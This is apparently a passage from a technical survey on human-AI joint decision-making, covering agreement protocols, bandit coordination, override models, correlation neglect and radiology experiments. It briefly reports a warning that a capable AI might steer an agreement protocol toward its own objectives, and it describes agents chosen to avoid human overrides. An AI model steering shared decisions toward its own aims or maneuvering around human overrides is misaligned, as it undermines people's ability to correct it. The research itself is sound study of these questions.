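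The benchmark can still be much less accurate than the pooled answer. In the two-coin example, the best linear predictor is a constant 50%, so two parties who always say 50% match it. A joint class that included the rule "predict 100% if the coins differ and 0% if they match" would contain a perfect predictor, but the class would fail the weak-learning condition because neither coin is useful alone. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party could improve the predictions but a joint predictor could.

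Progress towards the benchmark can also be slow. For two Bayesians and linear predictors, the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/6), where K is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. The protocol also assumes that both parties participate honestly, and Collina and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might steer the outcome towards its own objectives. Their paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to future work. They expect such tests to be difficult with people and suggest starting with AI models that see different kinds of data, such as images and text.

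### Is agreement the best thing to aim for?

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) drops agreement as the goal and looks for short messages that lead to good decisions. It studies a single decision in which two parties with a common payoff have private observations and know how likely each pair of observations is. It measures a problem's difficulty by its *communication complexity*, the smallest number of bits that would allow the best possible decision. One bit is enough for the two coins.

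In some problems with communication complexity c, the parties immediately agree on which action is best but earn at most 2^(−c/2), on a scale where the maximum is 1. With c = 10, this is about 0.03. If the parties continue until they reach *lasting agreement*, meaning that the agreed action would never change however long they continued, they earn at least 2^(−c/2). However, reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. With 1,024 possible observations, that could mean on the order of a thousand rounds, while either party could state its observation in 10 bits.

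Finding a good short message is also difficult, because even a one-bit message divides the n possible observations into two groups, and there are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Bedaywi and colleagues first simplify the problem by placing observations in a limited number of groups. They choose the groups so that the average reward of each action stays nearly the same on every set of cases a short conversation could single out. Each party then reports only which groups its observation belongs to.

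Their algorithm finds such a protocol in polynomial time and comes within any chosen margin of the target payoff. The number of bits it uses does not depend on the number of possible observations, but it can grow exponentially with the communication complexity. They prove that, unless P = NP, some exponential growth is unavoidable for any efficient method that makes perfect decisions.

They also prove that if a problem meets the weak-learning condition, a short protocol exists for any fixed target payoff. Assuming that a short protocol exists is therefore the weaker assumption, and it covers cases such as the two coins, where agreement fails. But the designer needs a complete table of observations, probabilities and rewards. *Collaborative Prediction* does not need this table and can learn from cases as they arrive, so neither method replaces the other.

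### A sequence of cases is not a sequential decision

The protocols in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* and *Collaborative Prediction* run over many days, but they do not solve a Dec-POMDP. Their main theorems allow an adversary to choose each day's case after seeing everything that has happened so far, so the guarantees hold even if today's decision influences tomorrow's case. However, the regret in *Collaborative Prediction* compares the pair with the benchmark only on the cases that occurred, and ignores the cases that would have occurred if the pair had decided differently.

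Suppose a pair looks after one patient for ten weeks. Treating earns 0.8 a week. Waiting earns 1 the first time, but it leaves the patient so ill that no later action earns more than 0.2. A pair that waits in the first week and acts as well as possible afterwards earns 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. It has no regret, because every week it took the best action for the patient's current condition. If it had treated from the start, it would have earned 8.

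Applying the protocol separately at each step of a sequential problem would not fix this, because the parties exchange predictions only about today's outcome. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient is allergic to the drug planned for next week if this week's treatment fails. The allergy does not change the probability that the patient is ill today, so it does not affect the doctor's predictions. The doctor and the AI agent can agree on the pooled answer about the disease while the agent still knows nothing about the allergy. To plan as a single decision-maker would, they would have to pool what they know about every part of the state that could matter later.

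## How hard is it to learn to work with a partner one cannot see into?

Most models so far assume that each party knows the other's rule. When the AI agent reported a 50% chance of disease, the doctor could infer a likelihood ratio of four only by knowing how the agent had arrived at 50%. A doctor who starts using a new diagnostic program doesn't have this knowledge, and the program has no information about how the doctor will react to its output. They have to learn to work together from the results of their decisions.

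### A bandit problem with two players

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, treat this as a *bandit* problem, a name that comes from slot machines. In a bandit problem, someone chooses among the same options again and again and sees only the reward of the option they chose. In the two-player version, each round has five steps:

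1. The machine observes its own information about the case, x, such as a patient's record.
2. It sends the human a recommendation r, which can be an action, a risk score or a highlighted image.
3. The human observes r and some further information z, such as the result of an examination.
4. The human chooses one of K actions.
5. Both see the action and the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that they share.

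The cases are independent, so today's action doesn't change tomorrow's patient. Only what the parties have learned carries over from one round to the next.

The machine has N₁ possible rules for turning x into a recommendation r, and the human has N₂ possible rules for turning r and z into an action. The goal is to find the pair of rules that works best together. Regret is again the shortfall from the best available pair, here measured as the expected total over T rounds.

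Two obstacles make the search difficult. *Private information* means that the machine doesn't see z and the human doesn't see x. *Opacity* means that neither party knows the other's set of rules. The machine can't work out what the human would have done after a different recommendation, and the human can't tell which other recommendations the machine considered.

### What the two obstacles cost

Suppose there are a million rounds, two actions and 1,000 rules for each party. The table gives the regret and the number of rounds needed for the average loss per round to fall to 0.01. The second and fourth formulas leave out constant factors.

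| Situation | Formula | Regret after a million rounds | Rounds until average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither obstacle, guaranteed | √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)) | 7,400 | 550,000 |
| Either obstacle, unavoidable in the worst case | √(TN₁) | 31,600 | 10 million |
| Both obstacles, guaranteed by a coordination algorithm | √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)) | 235,000 | 550 million |
| Both obstacles, guaranteed by trying every pair | √(TN₁N₂) | 1,000,000 | 10 billion |

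Without either obstacle, both parties can work out which decision each of the million pairs of rules would have produced in this case. If they treat the patient and earn 0.9, they learn something about every pair that would have led to treatment. The number of pairs therefore enters the formula only through its logarithm.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove the lower bound with an example in which each round teaches the machine about only one of its 1,000 rules. Each rule always recommends its own number from 1 to 1,000. The human privately sees a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, looks up the entry with the recommended number, and takes action 2 if it is a one and action 1 if it is a zero. Action 2 always earns 1 and action 1 always earns 0. For the machine, this is the same as playing 1,000 slot machines with unknown odds, one per round, and the problem is no easier because the human has only two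 actions.

Opacity alone creates the same difficulty. In a second version of the example, both parties see the same code number, but only the human knows how to translate it into the list.

The example is artificial. Action 2 is always right, so a human who could choose freely would take it every time, but the proof restricts the human to one fixed rule. Bordt and von Luxburg also describe a class of problems in which the human may choose any action, to show that the result doesn't depend on this restriction.

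The parties can try every pair of rules without communicating during the rounds by numbering their rules in advance and agreeing on a schedule. The schedule can depend on past rewards because both parties see them. But with a million pairs and a million rounds, they can try each pair only once. The guarantee is worthless here because no pair could lose more than 1,000,000 in that many rounds.

### Letting the human choose the machine's rule

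The coordination algorithm does much better by letting the human tell the machine which rule to use. The human doesn't need to understand the machine's rules, only to refer to them by number. Each round goes as follows:

1. The human keeps a weight for every pair of rules, which is the same for all of them at first. The human picks a machine rule at random, favouring those that appear in pairs with high weights.
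2. The machine applies that rule to x and sends the recommendation.
3. The human works out which action each of their own rules would take, given the recommendation and z, and picks an action at random in proportion to the weights.
4. After seeing the reward, the human lowers the weight of every pair that contains the chosen machine rule and would have led to the same action. The further the reward falls short of 1, the more these weights fall.

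The last step also corrects for how rarely each combination comes up. Suppose the human picks one machine rule 10% of the time and then treats half the time, and treatment earns 0.8. The shortfall is 0.2, but the human sees it in only 5% of rounds, so the algorithm counts it as 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. Over all rounds, this averages to the true shortfall of 0.2.

One reward therefore gives information about many of the human's rules but only one of the machine's. This is why N₂ appears only inside the logarithm, while N₁ also appears outside it. The proof treats each pairing of a machine rule with an action as a separate option, so the human in effect faces a standard problem with 2,000 actions instead of two.

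The guarantee is about seven times the lower bound, apart from the unknown constant, so no other method could improve on it by much in the worst case. The practical remedy is to give the machine fewer rules. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that developers often derive a few candidate programs from past data and test which one works best with people, a process that resembles the algorithm. With five candidates instead of 1,000, the guaranteed limit on regret falls from 235,000 to about 13,000, but the developers then depend on one of the five being good.

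The results also apply to idealised parties. Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that no person could carry out these updates, and that trying rules at random is often unacceptable in medicine. They suggest that "the human" could stand for many doctors who collectively learn how to use a program, and that experiments could be confined to controlled studies.

### When the parties can learn separately

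The difficulty comes from the fact that the best rule for one party can depend on the other's rule. Suppose the machine can show a red or a green light, and neither colour has an agreed meaning:

| | Human treats on red | Human treats on green |
|---|---|---|
| Machine shows red for ill patients | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Machine shows green for ill patients | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Neither party can tell which of its rules is better without knowing which rule the other is using. In the opposite case, which Bordt and von Luxburg call *policy-space independence*, the difference in expected reward between any two of the machine's rules is the same for every human rule. If switching from one machine rule to another gains 0.1 with one human rule, it gains 0.1 with all of them. It follows that the same holds with the roles reversed.

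Under this condition, each party can run a standard learning algorithm and ignore the other's learning. Their regret is then at most √(8T × max(K, number of possible recommendations) × ln(max(N₁, N₂))). With two possible recommendations, this bound is about 10,500, close to the 7,400 for parties with neither obstacle.

A fixed division of labour satisfies the condition. If the machine decides all cases with a clear scan and the doctor decides the rest, an improvement in the machine's rule is worth the same whatever the doctor does. But the parties can't learn the division itself at the same time. The condition also holds whenever one party never changes its rule, as in *learning to defer*, a common approach in which the machine either chooses an action or hands the case to a human whose behaviour is fixed. With two actions, there are three possible recommendations, and the bound is about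 12,900.

Independence alone isn't enough. The human in the lower-bound example also has a fixed rule, but the machine can choose among 1,000 recommendations, so the bound is again 235,000. Short recommendations alone may not be enough either. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that if the machine can only recommend one of two actions and the human is still learning when to overrule it, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rules.

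### Steering a human whose model is wrong

Most designers avoid the two-sided problem by assuming that the human's rule is fixed, so that the AI agent faces a single-agent problem.

In the simplest version, the AI agent already knows the rule the human follows. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a human and an AI agent with the same reward but different transition functions. For example, both want to arrive quickly and safely, but the human overestimates the risk of an accident. The AI agent, whose model is correct, commits to a policy first. The human then responds with the policy that is best according to the human's own model.

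In their simulations, the human can override the AI agent by paying a cost, which represents effort. Suppose a car can use a fast, middle or slow lane, with true values of 10, 8 and 5. The human believes the values are 2, 6 and 7. If the AI agent picks the fast lane and overriding has a cost of 2, the human expects 7 − 2 = 5 from moving to the slow lane and only 2 from staying, and therefore overrides. The pair actually earns 5 − 2 = 3. The results for three different costs are:

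| AI agent picks | Override cost 0.5 | Override cost 2 | Override cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | 4.5 (overridden) | 3 (overridden) | 10 |
| Middle lane | 4.5 (overridden) | 8 | 8 |
| Slow lane | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If overriding carries a penalty of 2, the AI agent should pick the middle lane, the best one the human will accept. An agent that assumes the human shares its model picks the fast lane and earns 3, less than the 5 it would earn by adopting the human's mistaken model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations when the penalty was small. As the penalty rose, the human interfered less and the results approached the optimum.

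The AI agent can do slightly better still by choosing its lane at random. Suppose the human knows the agent's policy but has to decide whether to override before seeing which lane it picks. If the agent picks the fast lane just under a quarter of the time and the middle lane otherwise, the human expects slightly more than 5 from not interfering, while the true average is almost 8.5. Random policies also had a slight advantage in the simulations.

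Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that an AI agent that ignores the disagreement between its model and the human's loses at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and d is the largest total difference between the two models' probabilities for the next state. If the human believes the chance of an accident is 1.5% and the truth is 1%, d is 0.01, because the chance of no accident is also off by half a percentage point. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 8, while the highest possible total discounted reward is 20 if each reward is between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore of little use unless the two models are nearly identical.

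Any two-player game with separate rewards can provably be rewritten as a game with one reward and two models of the world. A disagreement about facts can therefore produce the same conflicts as a disagreement about goals, so agreeing on the goal doesn't make the problem easy. This result also implies that finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard.

### Learning about the human from overrides

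An AI agent rarely knows in advance what its user believes. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) let the agent learn those beliefs in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*. They use "centaur" to mean a decision-maker that is half human and half AI. At each step, the AI agent proposes an action, and the human either allows it or incurs a penalty c to replace it.

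They assume that the human overrides the proposal a if

V − Q(a) > c

where V is the total reward the human expects from the action they think best, and Q(a) is what they expect after accepting a. Both follow the human's own model, which may be wrong. The human also assumes that the AI agent will do what the human would want from the next step onwards. This optimism is a simplification, but it means that the human doesn't have to predict the agent's future behaviour.

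The AI agent's problem is then a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, a POMDP in which the hidden state includes unknown features of the problem. Here those features are the human's traits, such as the override cost, how impatient the human is, or how much they exaggerate a risk. Every response from the human is evidence about these traits. In the lane example, suppose the AI agent knows the human's estimates but not the override cost. If the human overrides the fast lane, the agent learns that the cost is below 5. If the human accepts the middle lane, the agent learns that the cost is at least 1. As in any POMDP, the optimal policy takes the value of learning into account, and here it weighs that value against the risk of an override.

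In one simulation, a human wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to doughnuts on the way. The human divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + γt, where γ now measures impatience. Suppose γ is 2, a doughnut is worth 4, and a vegan meal three steps beyond it is worth 10. Five steps before the doughnut shop, the meal is worth 10/17 = 0.59 to the human and the doughnut 4/11 = 0.36. One step before the shop, the meal is worth 1.11 and the doughnut 1.33, so the human chooses the doughnut.

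In the simulation, the AI agent drives and knows neither the human's impatience nor the override cost. With an impatient human, there were three outcomes:

- If overriding had a cost of 0.2 or less, the human always took over and stopped for a doughnut.
- If the cost was between 0.21 and 0.4, the human overrode the shortest route but accepted a detour that was two steps longer and avoided the shop. The AI agent tried the shortest route first and switched after the human overrode it.
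- If the cost was higher, the human accepted the shortest route.

In another simulation, each move failed 10% of the time, but the human believed that straight moves failed 55% of the time and diagonal moves always failed. The AI agent inferred the human's model within about ten steps, and the pair then did better than the human alone. When the AI agent had the wrong model and the human had the right one, the agent learned from overrides and came to behave almost as well as the human.

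### The same observations can lead to different beliefs

In these simulations, both parties saw the full state. When they don't, there is a further problem, which Çelikok and colleagues call the *belief alignment problem*. Two parties who share every observation can still have different beliefs if they disagree about what the observations mean.

One example is a version of RockSample in which the human thinks the robot's long-range sensor is much worse than it is. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time, the human believes it is right 55% of the time, and both start with a 50% belief that a rock is good. After one "good" reading, the AI agent's belief is 95% and the human's is 55%, so the human may not let the robot collect the rock. It would take 11 good readings in a row to bring the human to 90%, and driving over to inspect the rock might be quicker. The earlier result that sharing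 all observations turns a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP therefore depends on both parties using the same model.

Random changes in the state also bring beliefs together, because they make old information less relevant. In the medical example, a week of treatment cures 60% of ill patients. If the AI agent puts the probability that the patient is ill at 90% and the doctor puts it at 50%, their probabilities that the patient will still be ill after a week of treatment are 36% and 20%. Rocks don't change, so in RockSample only more measurements can close the gap, and each one takes time. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that in some tasks it may not be worthwhile for the AI agent to persuade the human.

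### Estimating whether a person will comply

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler description of the human and tests it on people. A participant steers a simulated robot across a frozen lake. The participant and the robot each see only some of the dangerous squares and make mistakes about which squares are slippery, and fog hides parts of the lake from the participant. After the participant picks a move, the robot can carry it out, interrupt or take over, with or without an explanation. The participant can then accept or oppose what the robot did.

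The hidden trait is how likely the person is to comply. The robot represents its uncertainty with *beta distributions*, which are easy to update by counting acceptances and refusals. If the robot initially treats every probability of compliance as equally likely, three acceptances and one refusal give an estimate of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 67%. The robot uses its estimates to simulate how the person would respond to different interventions, and picks the one with the best expected result.

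Natarajan and colleagues found in two experiments, with 30 and 28 participants, that the robot's style of intervention affected performance and people's preferences. Their adaptive method significantly improved team performance, trust and how much people liked the robot.

The method tracks the person's compliance but not what they may have seen. If someone refuses to change course because they can see that the next square is safe, the robot concludes that they are less compliant and learns nothing about the square. A robot with a joint belief about the lake and the person could consider both explanations, as Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent did with an adviser of unknown quality.

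### If the human adapts too

If the human's rule is fixed, designers can use existing POMDP algorithms, and the AI agent can start with a human it has not worked with before and improve with experience. But this approach has the same limits as the super-policy. The pair might do better if both changed their rules, and the AI agent's model becomes wrong if the human changes and the agent doesn't detect it.

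The human and the machine can fail to coordinate when each assumes the other's rule is fixed. In the example of the red and green lights, suppose the machine shows red for ill patients and the human treats patients when the light is green, so they earn 0.1. If only one of them switches, they earn 0.9 from then on. If both switch at the same time, they are still mismatched, and they can go on switching forever. Bordt and von Luxburg's algorithm avoids this because the human chooses the rules for both.

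Dimitrakakis and colleagues justify their fixed human by assuming that the human has already finished adapting to the AI agent. This covers a driver who has learned what the car will do, but not one who revises an exaggerated fear of accidents after months in the middle lane and would now accept the fast lane.

Çelikok and colleagues leave humans who adapt to future work. When the human and the AI each model the other, the chain of beliefs about beliefs could go on forever, so Çelikok and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of levels, as people seem to do.

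### Learning from old records

Studying records of past decisions is another way to learn about a partner, and it avoids experimenting on anyone. Fu and colleagues model a human and a machine who take turns acting to maximise the sum of their rewards. The records they consider are made from the human's side and include the human's private information, both parties' actions and both rewards, but not the machine's private observations.

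Suppose the AI agent that runs the infusion pump sometimes raised the dose at night. On half the nights, its sensors showed a problem that the records leave out. Without a higher dose, the patient's score is 0 on those nights and 4 on others, and a higher dose always adds 1. Because the agent raised the dose mostly on nights with a problem, the average score is 2.07 with a higher dose and 2.73 without one, so raising the dose looks harmful in the records even though it helps.

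Fu and colleagues correct for this with the partner's previous action, which they use as an *instrumental variable*. This is something that influences an action but is unrelated to the hidden fact. Suppose the doctor ordered extra fluids on half the mornings, without knowing how the night would go, and this made the AI agent 30 percentage points more likely to raise the dose. The usual method divides the change in the average score by the change in how often the agent acted. But it requires the fluids to affect the score only through the dose, and here they also add 0.3 directly:

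| | No fluids | Fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a higher dose | 20% | 50% |
| Average score | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Variance of the dose decision | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of dose decision and score | −0.24 | −0.15 |

The usual method gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, twice the true effect. Fu and colleagues allow for direct effects by also using the last two rows. The hidden problem contributes −0.4 to the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) in both columns, so it cancels out when we subtract one covariance from the other. The change in covariance divided by the change in variance is 0.09 / 0.09 = 1, the true effect. Fu and colleagues add further equations for cases in which the effect of one party's action depends on the other's.

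This works only under the strong condition that the hidden information doesn't affect both how often the AI agent acts and how much the action helps. The information can still affect how often the agent acts and how well the patient would do without the action, as it does here. The condition fails if the agent raised the dose mainly when its sensors showed that this would help, which is how a good partner would use private information. Fu and colleagues also assume that the agent's private information doesn't depend on the past once the recorded facts are known, which would exclude a hidden illness that lasts for weeks.

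Old records also contain little information about actions that the parties rarely took. Fu and colleagues therefore judge each pair of rules by the lowest reward plausible given the data. If one pair's estimated reward is 0.7, give or take 0.3, and another's is 0.6, give or take 0.05, they choose the second. They prove that the learned pair approaches the best one as the number of records grows, provided the records cover what the best pair would do.

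However, "best" here means best among pairs in which the machine uses only the public state and the human's last action. The records don't include the machine's private observations, so the method can't learn how to use them, and the pair may still fall short of the pooled optimum no matter how many records there are.

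## What happens when people weigh the AI's information wrongly?

A doctor who knows how accurate a diagnostic program is can still misuse its output, because accuracy doesn't show how much of the program's evidence the doctor already has. Suppose that in the original medical example, the AI agent has found nothing new and bases its report only on the doctor's own notes about the swelling. The correct probability of disease is still 43%, which is too low to justify treatment. A doctor who mistakes the report for a second, independent finding triples the odds twice, arrives at 69% and treats the patient, an error the doctor would not have made without the AI agent.

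The mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made this mistake systematically, and they use correlation neglect to explain when an AI agent's advice helps a person and when it does harm.

### How much harm double counting does

Suppose the doctor has to estimate how far a patient's ideal dose lies above or below the average. Across patients, this difference has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The doctor's signal H and the AI agent's signal A each equal the true difference plus an error with variance 1, and r is the correlation between the two errors. A doctor who assumes that the errors are independent gives equal weight to H, to A and to the average patient, so the estimate is (H + A)/3. Its mean squared error is

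1/9 + (4/9) × (1 + r)/2

The first term arises because the doctor moves the estimate a third of the way back towards the average patient. The second comes from the errors in the signals. The doctor gives the average of the signals a weight of 2/3, so its error variance of (1 + r)/2 is multiplied by 4/9. A doctor who knew r would give each signal a weight of 1/(3 + r) and have an error of (1 + r)/(3 + r). A doctor who had only H would use H/2 and have an error of 0.50.

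| Error correlation r | Doctor who allows for r | Doctor who assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

At r = 0.75, the second doctor gains nothing from the AI agent, and above that the advice does harm. At r = 1, the two signals are identical, and the doctor moves two thirds of the way towards their shared value when half would be right.

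Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of advice equals a perfect reasoner's gain from the AI agent's signal minus the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the perfect reasoner's. At r = 0.5, the doctor could gain 0.071 but loses 0.016 of it. At r = 0.75, the potential gain and the loss are both 0.033, so the advice has no net benefit. The theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker assumes that this distance is zero.

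### When to withhold the AI's signal

To explain where r comes from, Amin and colleagues divide each party's information into many small, independent cues. The *overlap coefficient* λ is the share of the AI agent's cues that the human already has. If the doctor and the AI agent each average four test results and have three of them in common, λ is 0.75. r equals λ when the two signals are equally accurate, as they are here.

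They argue that λ depends more on the field of work than on the particular AI system. If doctors have already read a quarter of what is in the digital records, about a quarter of whatever the AI agent takes from those records will already be familiar to them, however much it takes. A better system uses more cues, but the familiar share stays roughly the same. That share changes if the system gets a new kind of data or if doctors stop reading the records themselves.

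This lets them vary the AI agent's accuracy while holding the overlap fixed. They measure accuracy by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the error variance. If p₀ is the precision of the prior and p_H that of the human's signal, a person who neglects correlation is better off without the AI agent's signal whenever its precision is below

(p₀ + p_H)(2λ − 1)

If λ is below a half, this is negative, so the signal always helps. More than half of what it contains is then new. For the doctor above, p₀ and p_H are both 1, and the best arrangement is as follows:

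| Overlap | Human decides alone | Human decides with the AI's signal | AI agent decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Precision below 2.56 | Precision above 2.56 |
| 60% | Precision below 0.4 | Precision from 0.4 to 1.21 | Precision above 1.21 |
| 85% | Precision below 1 | Never | Precision above 1 |

The middle column is the region of complementarity. It exists only if the overlap λ is below 1/2 + p_H/(2(p₀ + p_H)), which is 0.75 here. With more overlap than that, the designer should pick whichever party is more accurate.

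An AI agent may run out of cues before it can outperform a person who uses its advice. Amin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that automation eventually wins if AI systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them. Suppose the doctor has ten cues with a precision of 0.1 each, and the digital records hold 20 such cues, five of which the doctor has read. The overlap is 25%, and the AI agent's precision can't exceed 2, short of the 2.56 it would need to match the doctor with advice. At that limit, the doctor with advice has an error of 0.31, against 0.33 for the AI agent alone, even though the doctor double-counts five cues. To do better than the doctor with advice, the AI agent would need information from outside the records.

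### The radiology experiment

The most detailed test of how experts combine their own information with an AI system's is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), first released in 2023. They hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experimental condition determined whether they also saw an AI system's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system had.

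Radiologists are expensive, so the experimenters had each of them work under all four conditions. In one version, the same radiologist read the same case four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget it. In another, the radiologists first assessed a case without the AI system's output, then revised their assessment after seeing it. The experimenters judged accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five senior chest radiologists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test.

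The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas showing them the clinical history did. Their probabilities moved towards the AI system's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI system was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

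Agarwal and colleagues then compared several models of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In the best-fitting model, radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI system's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treat the two as independent although both come partly from the same image. Underweighting alone could not explain the results, because a person who only underweights good advice still gains from it. Ignoring the dependence can make some diagnoses worse.

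The two mistakes can partly cancel. In the dose example with r = 0.75, suppose the doctor treats the AI agent's signal as half as precise as it is and also assumes the two signals are independent. The estimate becomes 0.4H + 0.2A, with an error of 0.48. If someone persuades the doctor to trust the AI agent fully but doesn't mention the overlap, the error rises to 0.50. Training that corrects only the more visible mistake could therefore make radiologists less accurate.

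The experiment used an old AI system, trained on about 250,000 X-rays and described by its developers in 2019. The trial ran from January to May 2022, according to *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), one of the study's two registrations. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence about current systems. The updating mistakes were the radiologists' own and may well persist with newer software, particularly since a system that also read the clinical history would overlap more with what a radiologist knows.

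### When nobody knows how reliable the AI is

Amin and colleagues assume that the human knows how accurate the AI agent is and is wrong only about the overlap. Someone using a new model for a new kind of question often doesn't know its accuracy either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines when such a person can be certain of gaining from the AI's predictions. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments and immediately see how closely its predictions match the scientist's own, but has to run the experiments to find out which predictions are correct.

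The model therefore assumes that the human knows how closely the two sets of predictions move together, but knows only a lower limit on how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If the human is sure that the human's and the AI's errors are not positively correlated, any lower limit above zero guarantees a gain. Otherwise, a gain is guaranteed if and only if the AI's predictions are certain to covary more with the truth than with the human's own best predictions. If they don't, the AI may be agreeing with the human only because it makes the same mistakes.

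In the dose example with r = 0.5, the AI agent's signal has a covariance of 0.75 with the doctor's own best estimate and 1 with the truth. A doctor who knew both covariances could reduce the error from 0.50 to 0.43. If the doctor knows only that the covariance with the truth is at least 0.9, a cautious rule guarantees an error of at most about 0.47. If the doctor knows only that it is at least 0.7, no rule that uses the AI agent guarantees any improvement, even though the signal is just as good.

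The same paper checks the condition with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two sets of human predictions. One contains 7,383 forecasts of world events and economic series, and the other contains predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for the forecasts and 0.22 for the experiments. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

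Combining the human and AI predictions added almost nothing. For the forecasts, statistically recalibrating the human predictions cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the AI's predictions left it at 0.154. For the experiments, adding the AI's predictions reduced the recalibrated human error by about 3%. Some prompts told the model to correct likely human errors, argue against the obvious view or look for what others had missed. Only a contrarian prompt on the social science experiments made the human and AI errors negatively correlated, and the gain there was 6.5%.

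### Why a fixed habit cannot beat the better member

A person who doesn't know when the AI is right may fall back on a habit, such as following it most of the time. Suppose a doctor and an AI agent judge 100 cases with these results:

| | AI agent right | AI agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 5 |

The doctor alone is right 70 times and the AI agent 85 times. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI agent in 25, and only the doctor in 10. If the doctor follows the AI agent in 80% of their disagreements, chosen at random, the pair is right 60 + 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 times. Whatever the percentage, the pair can't get above 85. To do better, the doctor has to recognise some of the ten cases in which only the doctor is right.

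Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into formal conditions. They record whether the human's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. If the final decision always matches the two parties when they agree, their definitions imply that the pair beats the AI only if it overrules the AI correctly more often than incorrectly, and beats the human only if the AI corrects the human more often than it misleads them. They also summarise a related 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy cannot in general beat the better party.

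In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI system discourages people from correcting it. In the table, for example, the AI agent is right in 25 of its 35 disagreements with the doctor, so a doctor who has noticed this may stop objecting. The pair then scores 85, because the doctor no longer corrects the AI in the other ten cases. Campagner and colleagues also found that pairs could still outperform both members when people relied too readily on the AI, as long as the two tended to make different errors.

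People can follow the same kind of habit with numbers. Suppose an AI agent predicts a shop's weekly sales perfectly, except that it can't see promotions, which add 40 sales. It predicts 100 every week, so actual sales are 100 in an ordinary week and 140 in a promotion week. The shopkeeper's own estimates are 80 and 140. A shopkeeper who always averages the two predictions gets 90 and 120, but would be right every week by using the AI agent's prediction and adding 40 during promotions. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong study this naive weighting of advice by people with private information. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, their work shows that the bias shrinks when people can see which features the algorithm uses. In this example, a shopkeeper who saw that the AI agent doesn't use promotions would know to adjust for them.

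### How often pairs achieve complementarity

The same source reports the broadest evidence on the question, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The advice can still have helped people. In the example, the pair's score of 82 would count as a failure by this measure, although the doctor scored only 70 without help.

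Amin and colleagues list exceptions in which AI advice improved performance in medical imaging, in image classification and, in a 2025 study, among call-centre workers. All the studies in the meta-analysis, and most of these successes, involve AI systems much weaker than current ones. Stronger systems could raise or lower the average. They have more to contribute, but they also set a higher standard for the pair to beat and leave people fewer errors to find.

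Comparing a pair with its better member also doesn't show why the pair failed. Neither party may have had anything to add, or they may have combined their information badly. Guo and others (2025) separate these explanations by measuring how much a further signal would improve the best attainable payoff, the same measure used to value the doctor's examination. If that value is high but the pair's payoff doesn't rise, people are using the information badly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* cites an earlier paper by Guo and others (2024) as evidence that people fail to benefit from AI predictions even when those predictions contain useful information they lack.

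### Advice that makes people stop looking

Even a person who weighs every piece of evidence correctly can make worse decisions with advice. The doctor in the dose example receives a signal and then decides, but in practice doctors can order more tests after seeing an AI agent's recommendation. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses how much further to investigate, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the investigation removes.

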